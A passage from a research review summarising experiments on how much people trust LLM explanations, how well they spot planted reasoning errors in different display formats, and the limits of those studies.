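A larger, preregistered experiment had similar results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with responses the researchers had prepared using GPT-4o. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 percent and with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. Agreement with wrong answers was high without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification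 at 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so they apparently could not tell justifications for right answers from those for wrong ones.

Links to sources worked better. When shown without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers to 73.4 percent and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2 percent, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it did not. With no explanation, the average was about 73 percent, so the contradictions mostly cancelled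 the explanations' persuasive effect. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so other differences between the questions could have affected agreement.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that they mostly could not solve. Each participant saw eight problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong.

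| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (percent) | Wrong answers accepted (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table supports this only weakly. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, but each figure comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference could easily be chance. The 7-point drop with two-sided arguments could easily be chance too, although Si and colleagues also found that showing both sides made people less likely to accept wrong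 verdicts.

Participants were poor at telling whether a trace helped them. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6 percent and judged 66.7 percent correctly.

Some studies report only benefits from explanations. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered questions about how far one party should trust another, and explanations raised their accuracy by about 29 percent and their confidence by about 25 percent. But the study did not compare sound explanations with unsound ones.

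### The same answer with a sound or a flawed explanation

Explanations of wrong answers are always unsound, but the experiments above do not separate sound explanations of right answers from unsound ones. To measure the effect of soundness itself, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only the reasons.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed each of 68 participants six answers to factual questions. One answer was that Miami is not on the American West Coast. The sound explanation was that Miami is in Florida, on the Atlantic. The flawed one was that Miami is in California, that it is on the Atlantic, and that it is therefore not on the West Coast.

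Participants accepted 94 percent of answers with a correct explanation and 86 percent with a flawed one. Average trust in the information fell from 4.09 to 3.81 out of 5, and confidence in the decision from 5.77 to 5.47 out of 7. The flaws had some effect, but a sentence about the model's certainty had at least as much. Participants accepted 96 percent of answers when the explanation ended with a statement of confidence and 84 percent when it ended with a statement of doubt.

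The 86 percent does not mean that most people missed the flaws. Someone who notices that Miami is not in California should still accept that it is not on the West Coast. Some participants wrote that the reasoning had seemed inconsistent even though the answer seemed right. Sun and colleagues also asked after each answer whether the explanation seemed correct, which would measure noticing more directly, but their paper gives no results for that question. It does say that flawed explanations reduced trust more than showing none, but the experiment cannot support this, because every condition included an explanation. (One group had to click to see it.)

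### Asking people to find the error

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether people can find errors. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 wrote solutions in six formats to math word problems, HotpotQA questions and logic puzzles. The researchers kept 27 problems for which all six solutions reached the right answer, then planted a single error in some of the solutions.

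Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and had to pick the faulty step or say there was none. Other problems tested whether participants understood the structure of a solution and how much they would rely on it. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Format | What it shows | Correct solutions wrongly flagged | Planted errors located | Participants who preferred it |
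|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | A direct answer | 12.5 | 60.0 | 6 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | Steps in order | 7.7 | 95.5 | 22 |
| Self-consistency | One of five chains, with the level of agreement among them | 12.5 | 73.2 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 19.2 | 57.1 | 26 |
| Least-to-Most | A series of smaller problems | 20.8 | 90.5 | 22 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application | 17.4 | 52.2 | 14 |

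Plain chain of thought did best on both measures and also had the highest rating for reliance, 4.04 out of 5. Participants most often chose Least-to-Most as the best format for critical evaluation, yet it produced the most false alarms.

Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so these rates come from at most 50 judgments per format, split between correct and flawed solutions. The false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent could correspond to 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The gap in locating errors between the plain chain and Plan-and-Solve is harder to attribute to chance, but the solutions also differed in length and wording. Participants could also compare a flawed solution with correct ones for the same problem, which an ordinary reader cannot do.

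Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the reasoning the same and changed only how it looked. Their 125 participants each checked ten solutions to math word problems in one of four displays. The error detection rate was

- 73.5 percent with plain text,
- 80.6 percent with highlighted text that appeared one step at a time,
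- 82.5 percent with lines of pseudo-code, and
- 85.6 percent with a graph.

The graph has a node for each quantity and a link for each operation. For example, one problem asks for the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A graph of the solution would link the tile counts and tile size to the width (5 feet) and length (10 feet), and then link those to the area (50 square feet). People using graphs also took less time per solution, 58 seconds compared with 65 for people using plain text.

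This doesn't contradict the finding that plain chains worked best, because Lim and colleagues' formats changed the reasoning as well as its layout. However, 450 of the 500 solutions in Zhou and colleagues' pool contained an error, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how often readers would raise false alarms when most explanations are sound.

### Tracing a flagged step to its premises

Long chains are harder to check, because a step may rest on something dozens of lines earlier. ReasonDiag, the tool by Chen and colleagues that flags suspicious steps automatically, leaves the final judgment to the user and offers three linked views:

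- An overview shows the steps as circles along a line. Flagged steps are red, and red arcs connect them to later steps that depend on them.
- A second view groups the steps under short summaries and draws lines from premises to conclusions. A green circle with a red outline is a step that passed the check but depends on a flagged one, which makes it a possible propagated error.
- The third view is the original text, with flagged steps highlighted.

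Clicking on a flagged step shows the evidence for and against it if the suspected fault is factual, or its premises if the fault is logical. This matters because most flags are false alarms. About 44 percent of the false alarms occur because the program misjudges a few early steps and then flags the steps that depend on them. A user can dismiss a whole group of these false alarms by following the arcs back and checking where the group began.

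Sixteen people from a local university tried the tool on two chains of reasoning. A mathematics student followed the red path back from the final answer of a 97-step calculation and found the cause of the error, a subtraction in which the model borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Participants gave the tool an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. The display of how errors spread scored lowest, at 5.44, and one participant could not tell which steps were connected when many lines crossed.

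These are opinions rather than measured success rates, and no comparison group worked from plain text. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the tool works better than reading the text alone therefore still needs a controlled test.

### False facts and invalid steps

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a chain of reasoning dates the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992 and subtracts that from 2025 to find how many years have passed. The subtraction is the right step, but the telescope was launched in 1990, and only a reader who knows that or looks it up will find the error. In the Brazil explanation, by contrast, a reader can see that the two population figures cannot support "more than two thirds" without knowing whether they are accurate.

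Showing readers arguments for and against a claim does not always help them detect false facts. One false claim in Si and colleagues' experiment was that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins as a baseball manager. GPT-3.5 ranked him third when arguing for the claim and fifth when arguing against it, so a reader needed another source to decide between them.

Participants using ReasonDiag could diagnose plain factual errors immediately from the evidence it supplied, but subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required subject knowledge. Chen and colleagues report this as an observation and do not give separate success rates for the two types of error.

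The experiments do not establish which kind of flaw readers miss more often. Si, Kim, Palod and their colleagues measured responses to answers and did not label individual steps. Sun and colleagues used both factual and logical flaws but reported them together. Lim and colleagues planted wrong calculations and wrong premises. The wrong calculations were invalid steps, but easy to check. The wrong premises contradicted the problem or an earlier step, so participants could find them without outside knowledge. Participants could also choose "Missing reasoning step", but it was never the right option.

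Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring both. They analyze nine types of error separately, including invented information, missing steps and contradictory steps. But in school mathematics the problem supplies nearly all the facts, so a reader can spot an invented number by rereading the question. None of these experiments isolates explanations like the one about the Grand Canyon, in which every premise is true and the answer is right but the reasons do not support it.

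### Participants, stakes and models

Most participants were crowdworkers or students, and knowledge of the subject seems to matter. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew the answer to a problem correctly judged 80 percent of the model's answers when they saw no explanation, compared with 47 percent for people who could not solve it. Explanations raised accuracy to between 51 and 59 percent among people who could not solve the problem but did not improve it among those who said they knew the answer, although some of these subgroups were small. A physician reading a medical explanation might therefore respond quite differently from a crowdworker reading about baseball.

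The stakes and conditions were also artificial. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgment, and Kim and colleagues asked participants not to search the web beyond the links provided. Someone making a medical or legal decision has more reason to check an explanation and more ways to do it. But participants were told to evaluate each answer, which someone using a chatbot at work may not do.

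The models that wrote the explanations are old, and in Kim's and Palod's experiments half of the answers were wrong by design. Current models make fewer mistakes, which gives readers less reason to look for them. If current models also contradict themselves less often, readers will see less of the cue that most often helped people resist GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts. Lim and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, but planted the errors themselves, so their results do not show how well people find the mistakes the model makes on its own.
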